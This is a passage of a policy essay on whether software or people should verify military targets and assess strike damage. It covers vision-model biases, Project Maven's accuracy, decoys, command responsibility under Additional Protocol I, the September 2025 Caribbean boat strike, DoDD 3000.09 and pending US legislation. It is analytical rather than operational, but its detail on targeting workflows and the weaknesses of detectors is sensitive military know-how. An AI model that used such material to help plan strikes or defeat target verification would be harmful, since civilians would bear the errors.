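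The models also guessed locations they hadn't been given. When shown images of undamaged homes from countries without recent major conflict, models with public weights reported damage in 19.3 percent of cases if they placed the scene in a conflict-affected country, and in 6.9 percent if they didn't. This bias would constantly affect models judging images from an aircraft over a war zone.

The study is a limited guide to military use. Most of the models ran with low reasoning effort, no analyst checked the answers, the images showed natural disasters and accidents, and most of the questions were yes-or-no. *HASTE* (2026), a paper on a damage-mapping platform, treats the reliability of such models on fine grades of damage as an open question.

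People can make the same error. Expectation contributed to deadly misreadings of drone video in Uruzgan and Kabul. The best models now have plenty of context and sometimes give it too much weight, so the old claim that software fails because it lacks context no longer fits them.

### What is known about Maven's accuracy

There is much less public evidence on how well machines detect objects in military imagery. A week after Project Maven's first combat trials began, its algorithm was identifying people, vehicles and types of buildings with about 80 percent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. That figure seems to conflict with Kraus's later account that more than half of the early detections were wrong. Both could be right if they measured different things, since a detector can find most targets even when most of its detections are false alarms, as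 in the launcher example.

Figures published in 2024 give the only direct comparison with people. In tests, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, while analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps did so 84 percent of the time. Maven did worse outside deserts, which dominated its training data. These results support the third premise, though the analysts also got about one object in six wrong. The published figures don't include how many false alarms Maven or the analysts raised, or how long the analysts took.

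Maven has gained newer models and many more users since that comparison, but no comparable test of its current accuracy appears to be public. Officials have mostly talked about speed, numbers of targets and the older systems that Maven replaced. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence for advocates' claim that Maven had made targeting more accurate, but that doesn't show that Maven made it less accurate. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, which summarizes the investigation, notes that policy changes also contributed to the rise in strikes and civilian deaths in Somalia.

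Without newer figures, any claim about whether analysts still beat Maven at identification relies on old data. The Pentagon could settle much of this question by repeating the 2024 comparison on unfamiliar terrain and publishing the result.

### Decoys, camouflage and the Kosovo tanks

In a test in late 2020, soldiers and Marines used algorithms and commercial satellite images to find an inflatable tank at an Army base in North Carolina, then passed its location to a missile unit, according to Republic World's *US Army's Scarlet Dragon Experiments Revolutionize Targeting with Maven Smart System*. The exercise counted as a success because the inflatable tank was the intended target. In a war, firing at it would have wasted a missile. The process took more than 12 hours at first and later less than a minute, which leaves much less time to check whether a target is real.

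The 1996 panel had already warned that an enemy could use decoys and camouflage to feed an aircraft false information. Draper and colleagues concluded that experienced people were needed to "see through and counter any new deception tactics". They were thinking particularly of fighters who mix with civilians and avoid military vehicles. But the best-known dispute about decoys concerns human judgments.

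That dispute is over how many tanks NATO destroyed in its 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, where Serbian forces used the milk-carton decoys. When the campaign ended, the Pentagon estimated that NATO had destroyed about 120 tanks. A NATO review that September lowered the count to 93 successful strikes on tanks. In May 2000 Newsweek reported that an Air Force team had searched the ground after the war and found only 14 destroyed tanks.

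The first estimate was about 30 percent higher than the NATO review's count and more than eight times the number of wrecks. Defenders of the higher count replied that Serbian forces could have removed damaged tanks before the inspectors arrived, so a missing wreck didn't prove a missed target. The dispute therefore doesn't establish how many decoys fooled the pilots. Even with months to review the evidence, pilots and analysts couldn't agree on the number of tanks within a factor of six. Software trained on damage reports from such a war would learn the mistakes in them.

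People do have some advantages against deception. An officer can tell analysts in the morning that the enemy is using a new kind of decoy, and they can look for it that afternoon. They can also ask why a tank would sit in an open field with no tracks leading to it. A specialized detector normally needs new training examples, so Pierson wanted a constant supply of them as adversaries modify their equipment. An officer can give a general-purpose model the same warning in writing, but the experiments with place names suggest that this might change its answers on every image, even those without decoys.

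Another weakness of software is that every copy of a model makes the same mistakes, so a disguise that fools one aircraft may fool the whole fleet. Using several different models may not help much. When Chen and colleagues took a majority vote of all 27 models, naming the place and date of a disaster still raised the false alarm rate by 12.3 percentage points. Analysts who took the same course and are looking at the same picture may also make the same mistakes, but a commander can ask someone with a different background.

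Adding another kind of evidence, such as heat or a side view, usually helps more in detecting a good decoy than changing whether a person or software judges the image. Software can also compare different kinds of evidence, so deception is a strong reason to collect more than one kind but a weaker reason to have a person judge it.

### Does the software need to understand?

Draper and colleagues also wrote that computers cannot comprehend the meaning of information, appreciate its implications, or judge consequences as people do. In their view, an unmanned vehicle cannot appreciate the effects of lethal force. This would remain a reason to keep people involved even if software labeled every vehicle correctly.

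An obvious reply is that only performance matters. An autopilot doesn't understand what a crash is, yet people trust it to keep an aircraft level. If a program predicts more accurately than an analyst whether a missile will hit a passing car, the people in the car are safer with the program, regardless of what it understands. A person who fully understands the gravity of an attack may still misjudge its consequences.

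The reply is strong where someone can check the answer, but a test covers only the cases someone thought to include. Understanding matters partly because it should carry over to other cases. Anyone who understands the question "Is this building damaged?" knows they can't answer it from a blank gray image, even if they have never practiced on one. Some of the models failed on blank images when the request named a disaster site and date. This failure is better evidence against them than a general statement about what computers can comprehend, because engineers can measure it and try to fix it.

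The reply also depends on a definition of good performance, which some interpretations lack. In the case of the two men on the capsized hull, a high score may show only that the program agrees with whoever labeled the video. The same is true of judgments about how much weight to give a possible civilian death.

Keeping a person in the decision doesn't guarantee that anyone works out what a scene means. Bureau of AI describes a case from the 2019 US raid on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle, and a ground commander called in an attack on it. According to The Intercept and Airwars, the men inside were a farm worker and two of his friends. The friends died, and the farm worker lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim. If the reporting is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but people misjudged who was in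 it.

### Who gets the unfamiliar cases

Even if people handle unfamiliar scenes better than machines, that doesn't mean they should judge every scene. A commander could have software judge the ordinary scenes and analysts judge the unfamiliar ones, which would fit the 1996 panel's advice to decide function by function.

This arrangement works only if the software can identify unusual cases, and the evidence on that is discouraging. When the models in Chen and colleagues' study wrongly reported damage after being given a place name and date, their median stated confidence was 85 out of 100, close to the 90 they gave when they were right. Withholding every damage report with a confidence below 95 removed most of the bias, but it also lowered detection of real damage by about 21 percentage points and left a quarter of the cases unanswered. Asking each model the same question five times didn't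 help, because the models tended to repeat their mistakes.

Analysts would therefore have to check some of the cases that the software classifies as easy, such as a random sample and everything that could lead to a strike. That takes time, and the 1996 panel itself worried that people might be unable to process and interpret all the information quickly enough. The delay matters little for a bridge that will still be there tomorrow, but it makes even a better judgment useless for a missile in its first minutes of flight.

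Emergency mapping is a useful comparison because nobody objects to automating it for fear that a machine might decide to kill. Copernicus, the European Union's Earth observation program, produces damage maps within hours of a disaster. Cioppa and colleagues report that experts still make most of these maps by eye, although the work is slow, expensive and hard to scale up when several disasters happen at once.

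## Human responsibility and the law of attack

If an emergency mapper misjudges a building, rescuers may go to the wrong street. If an analyst misjudges one before a strike, people may die in it, and many critics of automation would want a human to make that judgment even if software made fewer mistakes. They think somebody should have to answer for an attack, which means explaining why it seemed justified and facing the consequences if it was not. Better software could defeat the argument from competence, but it would not by itself defeat this one. The argument from responsibility has two premises and a conclusion:

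1. An attack needs someone who can answer for it.
2. A person can answer only for what they were able to judge.
3. So a person must judge the evidence for every attack.

### Who can answer for a strike

The philosopher Robert Sparrow defended the first premise in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined a weapon that chose its own targets and committed a war crime, and asked who could be held responsible. The programmers could not have predicted its choices, the commander could not control them, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow concluded that using such a weapon would be unethical.

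Simpson and Müller disagreed in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). They thought the crucial question was whether a weapon distributes the risks of war fairly, and that some autonomous weapons could. Suppose human crews would wrongly kill 20 civilians in a campaign and software would wrongly kill 10. Keeping the crews so that someone can take the blame would then mean 10 more wrongful deaths. A government can also accept liability and pay compensation without finding any individual at fault.

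This is a serious objection, but it assumes that somebody knows the two numbers. Investigators who make an officer explain a strike may learn of errors that testing missed, so holding officers answerable is partly a way to find out how many civilians a method kills. Government liability can also do little for victims in practice. The US military rejected the claim of the farm worker who reportedly lost an arm in the 2019 raid in Syria.

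The second premise is weaker, because commanders already answer for much that they never see. An artillery commander does not inspect every fuze, but someone has tested a sample, and the commander knows roughly how often fuzes fail. Similarly, a commander could answer for a tested detector without viewing each image. Under Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, commanders can also be responsible for a subordinate's crime that they failed to discover, if they had information that should have warned them and did not take feasible steps to stop it.

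The second premise should therefore say that a commander who has not judged the images must at least have been able to judge the system that analyzed them. The commander would need to know how often the system is wrong, in what terrain and against which targets, and whether the current mission resembles the tests. A commander who knew only Maven's 2024 scores, about 60 percent correct and worse outside deserts, would have little basis for relying on it alone in a forested valley.

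The comparison with subordinates is also limited because Articles 86 and 87 concern breaches committed by people, and a program cannot commit one. If software labels a farmer as a fighter, there may be no subordinate's crime that the commander could have prevented. A court would have to find the fault in the commander's decision to rely on the software, or in the decisions of those who supplied it.

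Giving someone the job of judging an attack does not make them able to do it. The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, published a scenario in 2026 in which an ally's model recommends a target with a confidence of 0.94. The Australian commander has 90 seconds to decide, and the legal officer has 30 of those seconds to advise. Analysts whom the commander has never met spent 16 hours building the underlying pattern of life. The commander answers for the strike under Australian law, but has time to check little beyond whether the procedure looks right.

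The Pentagon assigns responsibility in much the same way. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defense official said responsibility for using an AI tool lawfully "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". This establishes who is to blame, but the operator may not have enough time or information to deserve that blame. If senior officers chose a tool nobody could check in the time allowed, they deserve a share of the blame too.

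The argument is easier to defend if it requires a person who can stop the attack and can judge either the evidence for that attack or the system's reliability in similar cases. Software could then sort imagery, and even identify targets, where good tests exist, but a person would have to look at the evidence when nobody has tested the software on similar scenes.

### The duties in Article 57

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I sets out what attackers must do to spare civilians. It addresses several of its duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The main ones are:

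- **Verify.** They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and not a civilian, a civilian object or something with special protection.
- **Limit the harm.** They must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, so as to avoid or at least minimize harm to civilians.
- **Weigh the harm.** They must not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".
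- **Cancel or suspend.** An attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

The United States signed the protocol in 1977 but never ratified it, so it does not bind US forces, but they still have duties of precaution and proportionality under customary law. The US law of war manual also requires feasible precautions to verify targets. Allies such as Australia and the United Kingdom are parties to the protocol. In the scenario from The Cove, the commander has to ask the legal officer, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?"

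Weighing the harm partly means estimating it, and software can help by counting people or predicting which walls a blast will bring down. But lives and military advantage have no common unit. Lawyers usually ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available. Designers who fix the weights in advance, as in the re-attack example, answer that question for every later attack.

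The duty to cancel is the hardest to meet when a commander approves a strike and then loses contact with the weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation 20 minutes after an aircraft detected the tanks. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. It isn't clear whether the swarm may search for them one by one, or whether the commander who approved an attack on the formation would be responsible if the swarm then broke the law. A tank that was in an open field when the commander approved the attack might now be next to a clinic.

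Article 57 does not specify to whom the change must become apparent, but it makes sense to read it as requiring planners to arrange for someone or something to notice. Otherwise, a force could avoid the duty by having nobody watch. An operator with a video link could do this, and so could software if tests showed that it could recognize a clinic or a crowd and break off the attack. A swarm with neither would be hard to use lawfully anywhere civilians might appear.

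### Does verification need a person?

When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol, it declared that "feasible" meant practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. The United States has accepted almost the same definition in a later treaty on mines and booby traps. Neither text specifies whether a person or a machine does the verifying.

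Article 57 places the duty to verify targets on those who plan or decide on an attack, and only people can have legal duties. But a person can use a tool to fulfill a duty, so the article doesn't reserve verification itself for people. Commanders have long relied on radar, and nobody expects them to see the aircraft themselves. The requirement to do "everything feasible" may even oblige them to use software. In the raid during Maven's early trials, an algorithm detected a farmer about 40 seconds before the people watching did. A commander who had that software and left it switched off would have trouble claiming to have done everything feasible.

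Suppose that staff propose 100 targets and that 10 of them are really civilian.

| Check before the attack | Civilian targets caught | Civilian targets attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 7 | 3 |
| Software alone | 8 | 2 |
| Both, and either can stop the attack | 9 | 1 |
| Person who accepts whatever the software reports | 8 | 2 |

If there is time for both checks, the duty to do everything feasible requires both, even though the software is better than the person. A force that dropped the person's check to save staff would attack one more civilian target. If a missile is about to launch and there is time for only one check, the same duty favors using the software. In the last row, the person adds nothing, like the analyst who approved every alarm. One question that The Cove proposes for legal officers, whether the target is lawful on the evidence held "independent of the AI", addresses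 this problem directly.

The numbers are invented, and a force would need real ones from scenes like those it expects to encounter. The legal answer could change between missions, because software might be better than people at spotting vehicles in a desert but worse at telling who is in them.

A force can also create its own shortage of time. If software proposes 1,000 targets a day and the staff can properly check 200, checking the rest is infeasible only because the force keeps to that pace. The definition of "feasible" takes military considerations into account, so a commander has good reason to hurry when missile launchers are about to fire, but much less reason when the target is a warehouse that will still be there next week. Article 57 doesn't specify how long checking must take, which leaves commanders a lot of discretion and makes it difficult to prove afterwards that they should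 have waited.

### Survivors and the second strike

A successful first strike can make a second one illegal. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on anyone *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. This includes people who have clearly surrendered and those too badly wounded to defend themselves, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. The United States is a party to the Second Geneva Convention of 1949, which protects shipwrecked members of armed forces in wars between states. Article 3 of that convention covers conflicts with armed groups and protects people who are out of the fight because of wounds or any other cause.

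A re-attack recommendation needs to state who is still in or around the target and whether they can fight, which an ordinary damage report may not include. A report that a truck is "60 percent destroyed" helps a commander who wants the truck gone, but the commander also needs to know about the people there to judge whether a second missile would be lawful. A soldier who keeps shooting from the wreck remains a lawful target. If a soldier lies still, the video may not show whether he is unconscious, dead or waiting for a chance to shoot.

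Software that detects people near a wreck could warn a crew that is looking only at the vehicle. But a program designed to recommend another strike whenever the target still works would not account for survivors unless its designers had planned for them. Even then, it would need some way to recognize surrender or incapacity, which an analyst would often have to infer from a few movements.

### The second strike of September 2, 2025

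The attack on the alleged drug boat in the Caribbean raised all these difficulties. The first strike left two men on a capsized hull, and a later one killed them, bringing the death toll to 11. The dispute about what the video showed also concerned how the law applied.

The first legal disagreement is over whether this was a war. The Trump administration maintained that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels. Many legal scholars replied that smuggling drugs is a crime, not an armed attack, so the military had no more right to kill suspected smugglers at sea than the police would have on land. If they are right, the first strike was already unlawful. But even if the administration is right, the law of war protected people who were out of the fight.

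The next disagreement is about whether the men were shipwrecked. Additional Protocol I defines the shipwrecked as people in peril at sea, because of some misfortune to them or their vessel, who refrain from any hostile act. The protocol did not bind the United States, but its definition helps explain the argument. Representative Smith's point that only a small part of the boat remained concerns whether the men were in peril. Senator Cotton's claim that they were trying to right the boat and stay in the fight concerns whether they were refraining from hostile acts. But men who right a boat full of cocaine are, at most, going back to smuggling. That counts as staying in the fight only if smuggling is fighting, so this disagreement depends on the first disagreement.

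If the men were shipwrecked, firing on them would be hard to justify under the US law of war manual, which gives an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order.

Admiral Frank Bradley, who was in command, justified the second strike on the grounds that he believed cocaine was still in the hull. Even if the cocaine was a lawful military target, which is disputed, he had to take account of the two men on top of the hull. The 41 minutes of discussion had left time to consider whether the men could be rescued first, or whether the strike on the wreck could be delayed.

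In November 2025 The Washington Post reported that, before the attack, Defense Secretary Hegseth had given a spoken order to kill everyone on board. Hegseth rejected the report, and Bradley told lawmakers that he had received no such order. The White House defended the second strike and said that Bradley had acted within his authority.

The case is uncomfortable for supporters of human control because an admiral made the decision with video and plenty of time, and still ordered an attack that many lawyers consider a crime. But because a person had decided, members of Congress could ask him for his reasons, and evidence about the cocaine could support or undermine them. If a program had struck again because the hull was still afloat, they could have questioned whoever wrote or approved the rule, but that person might never have considered two men clinging to a wreck. The admiral's accountability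 did not save the men, and lawmakers who heard his explanation still disagreed about whether he had done wrong.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) is the main US policy on autonomy in weapons. It requires designers to ensure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to a weapon's use of force. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

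The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons and that the human judgment it requires need not involve manual control. This corrects many news reports, which treat the directive as a ban, and the official who spoke to NOTUS, who claimed that under it a human has always been in the loop. People can exercise the required judgment beforehand by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A US government paper from 2018 called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of judgment varies with the weapon, the setting and even the function within a weapon.

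The directive therefore accepts much of the objection about the tested system. It lets a commander answer for a weapon without approving each target, but testers must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within limits of time and place that match the commander's intentions, or else break off or request more input from the operator. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this for urgent military need.

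According to Just Security, a natural reading of the directive is that the US military does not currently authorize any fully autonomous offensive weapon, but the Pentagon has not directly denied using one.

The larger gap, for imagery evaluation and damage assessment, is in what the directive leaves out. It does not apply to unarmed platforms, to munitions that an operator guides manually or to systems that are not weapons. Applied to the kinds of missions described earlier, it gives uneven results:

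| Arrangement | Does the directive apply? |
|---|---|
| An unarmed aircraft flies a verification pass and grades the damage itself | No, because the platform is unarmed |
| Software on the ground labels drone video and ranks targets | Probably not, because it is not a weapon system |
| A crew guides a laser-guided missile onto a launcher | Not to the missile, because an operator guides it |
| A drone finishes an attack on a target its pilot chose, after losing its link | Yes, but normally without senior review |
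| An unmanned jet chooses a ground target and fires without asking | Yes, with senior approval before development and before fielding |

A program could therefore misidentify a water truck as a launcher, report after the strike that the launcher had survived, and recommend a second missile without coming under the main US directive on autonomy in weapons. The officer who approved each strike would be exercising human judgment, but on evidence that the directive does not regulate. It is less clear whether the directive applies when an armed Reaper flies past to inspect the wreck, because the exemption covers only unarmed platforms but inspecting a wreck is not a use of force.

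The law of war still applies to the strike, no matter how its planners chose the target. The Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, which the directive repeats, also require personnel to exercise appropriate judgment and care in using AI and to remain responsible for it. But those principles are much less specific than the directive's testing and approval requirements.

CSIS argues that a chain of software leading to a strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. This would close most of the gap. It would also greatly extend the directive, since the same program may help plan both strikes and supply runs, and regulators would have to decide when it becomes part of a weapon.

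### The update that NSPM-11 ordered

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered on June 5 that the directive be updated within 90 days, by September 3, and reviewed every year. By early December there was no public report that the Pentagon had issued the update, so the January 2023 version remained the latest available to the public. By law, the defense secretary must tell the congressional defense committees about any change within 30 days, but the public may not hear of it.

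The memorandum gives only general guidance on what the new version should contain. The new version must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and be consistent with the administration's policy of adopting AI faster. That policy also calls for reliable and controllable systems, where "controllability" means the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A swarm might meet this definition if a person could watch it and press a stop button, even if that person had not approved any target. The paragraph on accountability makes commanders responsible for protecting free speech, privacy and civil liberties, but does not mention verifying targets or protecting survivors.

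Observers disagree about how much the update will change. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that it could radically alter the US approach to AI in warfare. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 version, told NOTUS that he was less worried because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. But he wanted Congress to put the human role in decisions about force into law.

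The Pentagon, meanwhile, is on a tight schedule to create a command for unmanned warfare. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reports obtaining a memo that called for nominating the commander by January 7, 2027, and for the command to begin operating by October.

### Congress and the defense bill

In June 2026 both armed services committees proposed rules on military AI in their versions of the 2027 defense bill. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the Senate committee's version as the more detailed. That version would write the directive's phrase about human judgment into law and require that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene in what it does and take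 manual control if it fails. Systems would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

The records could matter more than the phrase, because an investigator could use them after a mistaken strike to see what the software had reported and what the officer knew at the time, and so judge which was at fault. The Senate version would also set up a repository of failures and near misses, and put the Pentagon's operational test office in charge of checking that weapons work in realistic conditions. It is hard to hold a commander responsible for a weapon that nobody has tested, and the administration's budget request would have cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

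The House committee gave the Pentagon more discretion but addressed the directive's gap more directly. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the committee's bill would have the Pentagon write rules for AI that recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about using force, including systems for target development and engagement recommendations. The rules would clearly cover software that recommends re-attacks, and might cover a program that only grades damage if commanders used its grades to decide on second strikes. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". He said that a human planning staff has checks and balances built in, while it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached its decision.

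Williams (2026) reported in July, in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, that the full House had passed its bill 216 to 212. On December 8 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text agreed by negotiators from the two chambers, which Congress still had to vote on. Negotiators can alter or drop committee provisions, so the June versions show what each committee wanted, not what the law will be. Even the Senate version would largely leave the Pentagon to interpret "appropriate levels of human judgment".

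### The UN talks

Other governments use similar phrases. The Cove quotes the British standard of "appropriate human oversight" and a September 2025 statement in which 42 states called for "meaningful human control". The second phrase sounds stricter, but its supporters also have to decide what makes control meaningful and which step it applies to.

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions require consensus. According to the Congressional Research Service, about 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organizations have called for a ban. The United States opposes a ban and has argued that automated identification and targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians.

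In November 2026, governments decided to begin drafting international rules on autonomous weapons. Just Security had blamed the earlier slow progress partly on disagreements over how to define such weapons. The United States and Russia have also resisted binding rules, and either could block a treaty under the convention because it requires consensus. The drafters will face the same problem of scope as the Pentagon. If their rules cover only weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, they won't cover a program that interprets the video and leaves the last step to a person.

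## The case for giving these tasks to machines

On many missions, there is too much imagery for analysts to review, too little time to review it, or no working link to send it over. The case for automation is strongest on these missions, and each problem supports a different use of software. Too much imagery is a reason to have software look first, too little time is a reason to have it make the most urgent decisions, and a lost link is a reason to have software on board judge what the camera sees. This case doesn't depend on software being better than an analyst, because an analyst may not be available.

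### More video than anyone can watch

The commonly quoted figure that analysts can examine at most 4 percent of the intelligence collected comes from a Wall Street Journal report on the Iran campaign, which Political Wire's *How AI Is Turbocharging the War in Iran* (2026) quoted on March 8. The Decoder's summary of that report attributes the figure to US officers but gives no names or method, so it is an estimate by people who knew the job rather than a measurement. The figure also refers to "intelligence material," which includes much more than drone video.

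Other figures also suggest a large shortfall. In 2017 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then led Project Maven, described a sensor that films several kilometers at a time. *Drones to Get New AI Algorithms Under Project Maven* (Beinart, 2017) reports that about 20 analysts working around the clock could exploit only 6 to 12 percent of its data. The satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its images. At that rate, keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts (85 × 365). But Maxar sells imagery, and much of what its satellites photograph is presumably sea or farmland that no commander would ask about.

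The shortfall is much smaller for live video. Spak (2010) reports in *Military Can't Keep Up With Drone Intel* that US drones recorded about 24 years of footage in 2009. People watched all of it live for threats to troops, but analysts later reviewed only a small fraction to study insurgents' long-term movements. An average of about 24 cameras were running at any moment, which a few hundred people could watch in shifts.

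The volume of imagery is a weak reason to automate the last look before a strike, because a crew about to fire a missile also watches its own camera. It is a much better reason to automate the search of stored footage and wide-area images, which often nobody would otherwise examine. According to The Decoder's summary, Colonel Yishai Kohn, a planning official in Israel's defense ministry, says many potential missions "simply never happened" because nobody was free to assess the intelligence. Watching live video has limits too. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress that before Maven, analysts typically spent 16-hour days watching drone video for tiny anomalies.

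Software that searches all the video can be useful even if it misses a lot. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 hours of video contain 50 sightings of missile launchers, and staff have time to watch 40 hours, or 4 percent. They recognize 90 percent of the launchers in the video they watch, while the software flags 60 percent of the launchers in all 1,000 hours.

| Arrangement | Launchers found |
|---|---|
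| People watch 40 hours picked at random | 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 |
| People watch 40 well-chosen hours that contain half the launchers | 25 × 0.9 = 22.5 |
| Software searches everything and people check its alarms | 30 × 0.9 = 27 |

At two minutes per alarm, the staff could check 1,200 alarms in 40 hours, so the software would still do better even if 1,170 of them were false. But the middle row is probably closer to real practice than the top one, because analysts use tips and experience to choose what to watch. The 96 percent they never open may therefore contain less than 96 percent of what matters.

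A poor detector also uses up attention. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson explains why operators in Somalia switched off Maven's early algorithms. The software judged each frame of video separately, so its markers flickered on and off, and it marked everything. The developers also had to choose between drawing a box around a person and covering the person with a blob, which could hide a weapon on someone's shoulder. Such software can be worse than nothing for people already watching live video, but it does less harm on footage that nobody would otherwise have opened.

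The volume of imagery is not a reason to let software choose what to attack. If anything, better detection creates more work for the people who make that choice. Admiral Pierre Vandier, a senior NATO officer quoted by The Decoder, said the number of targets that AI can nominate "is just skyrocketing".

### Which decisions are short of time

One argument for using machines is speed, which matters when targets don't stay in place. DT Next's *Tech limits* describes Iranian crews who come out of bunkers to fire missiles. A surveillance drone can recognize them and alert a nearby ship or plane, which has to fire before they do. If the crew needs five minutes to fire and the American officer needs ten to decide, the officer's better judgment can't prevent the launch.

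Opponents can also force a military to act faster. A side that finds a target, decides and fires in one minute will destroy the launchers of a side that needs ten minutes. General Chris Donahue, who expanded Maven's support to Ukraine, said in Kraus's review, "Your adversaries are going to choose for you that you have to do this."

These are good reasons to automate some decisions, but mission-level decisions have very different deadlines. The times below are rough.

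| Decision | What sets the deadline | Time usually available |
|---|---|---|
| Warn an aircrew about a missile | The missile's flight | Seconds |
| Strike a launcher that is preparing to fire | The launch | Minutes |
| Strike a known warehouse | The commander's plan | Days |
| Strike a damaged launcher again | Its next possible launch | Minutes to hours |
| Strike a damaged bridge again | The enemy's next crossing, or repairs | Hours to days |
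| Judge the damage to a buried plant | Repairs, or a political decision | Days to months |

The best-documented time savings in the Iran campaign came from getting threat intelligence to aircrews within seconds. Automating this task is easy to defend because a false warning usually leads to a needless turn, while a late one can lead to the loss of an aircraft.

Verification after a strike is often less urgent because a fallen bridge stays where it is. An aircraft may have to film a wreck within the hour, before the enemy tows it away, but an analyst can study the film the next day. Judging the damage becomes urgent when a launcher may fire again, when troops are waiting to cross a river under enemy guns, or when the only armed aircraft nearby is running out of fuel. In other cases, software can save more time by delivering reports than by judging damage. The Pentagon's joint test of damage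 assessment found that message formats and unconnected databases caused delays of hours.

Faster detection can help keep a person involved in the decision. Suppose a launcher is visible for ten minutes before it fires, and a commander needs four minutes to judge the evidence. If an analyst spots the launcher after seven minutes, the commander has only three minutes left, whereas if software spots it after one minute, the commander has nine.

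Whether commanders get those extra minutes depends on whether the force uses them to check each target more carefully or to attack more targets. Steven Feldstein, the former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and were surprised when the war in Iran didn't bear them out. Faster decisions also don't help against launchers that nobody has found. DT Next points out that Iran can launch its Shahed drones from the back of a pickup truck and has too many trucks for automated surveillance to catch every launch.

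The pressure to act quickly on mobile targets can also lead to hasty checks of fixed ones. On February 28, a US missile hit a school in Minab, killing more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a military base but had long been a school. The Arms Control Association reports a preliminary Central Command assessment that US maps didn't show the change, and that the building was on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Other officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed "human error in wartime". Whichever account is right, the building could not move, so the argument from speed would not excuse a hasty check.

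The claim about opponents is difficult to test. Kraus reports that when Manson asked a Chinese official about Beijing's plans for AI in war, the official replied that it is very difficult to know what is in an enemy's mind. Each side can therefore justify moving hastily by guessing that the other is doing the same.

### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

The argument from speed became official policy on January 9, 2026. In its memo *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, the Department of War (2026) told its senior leaders that military AI would be a race "and therefore speed wins". It asked them to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning that a system doesn't quite do what its users intend.

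The memo set up seven projects. Agent Network, the one closest to targeting, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to carrying out strikes. Swarm Forge pairs combat units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with AI and against it. Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". The other four cover simulation, deterrence, office work, and AI tools for all personnel.

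The memo also calls for troops to have the newest AI models within 30 days of public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not set by statute, and the memo lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers".

Most of the strategy concerns how quickly the military adopts software, not how quickly a crew decides. The Pentagon could install a damage-grading program within a month and still give analysts an hour to check each grade. So the strategy doesn't by itself determine which decisions people should keep, though it adds pressure to shorten every step that takes time.

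The 30-day target is more worrying, because commanders need to know how often their software is wrong, and a new model may make different mistakes. The Department of War's listed measures of success include deployment speed, cycle time, usage and mission impact, but not error rates. Hegseth has also halved the staff of the office that oversees operational testing, according to a Brennan Center report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*.

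Supporters of the strategy can fairly reply that old software is dangerous too, because a detector that passed every test last year may miss this year's decoys. Quick updates are the obvious remedy, but the need for them is a reason to test faster, which would probably take more testers.

### When the link fails

In principle, more analysts would solve the volume problem, but they can't help an aircraft whose video never reaches them. Manson says in her interview with Bateman that US planners worry about jamming in a war over Taiwan, where running a cable from a ship to the drone wouldn't be enough to get around it.

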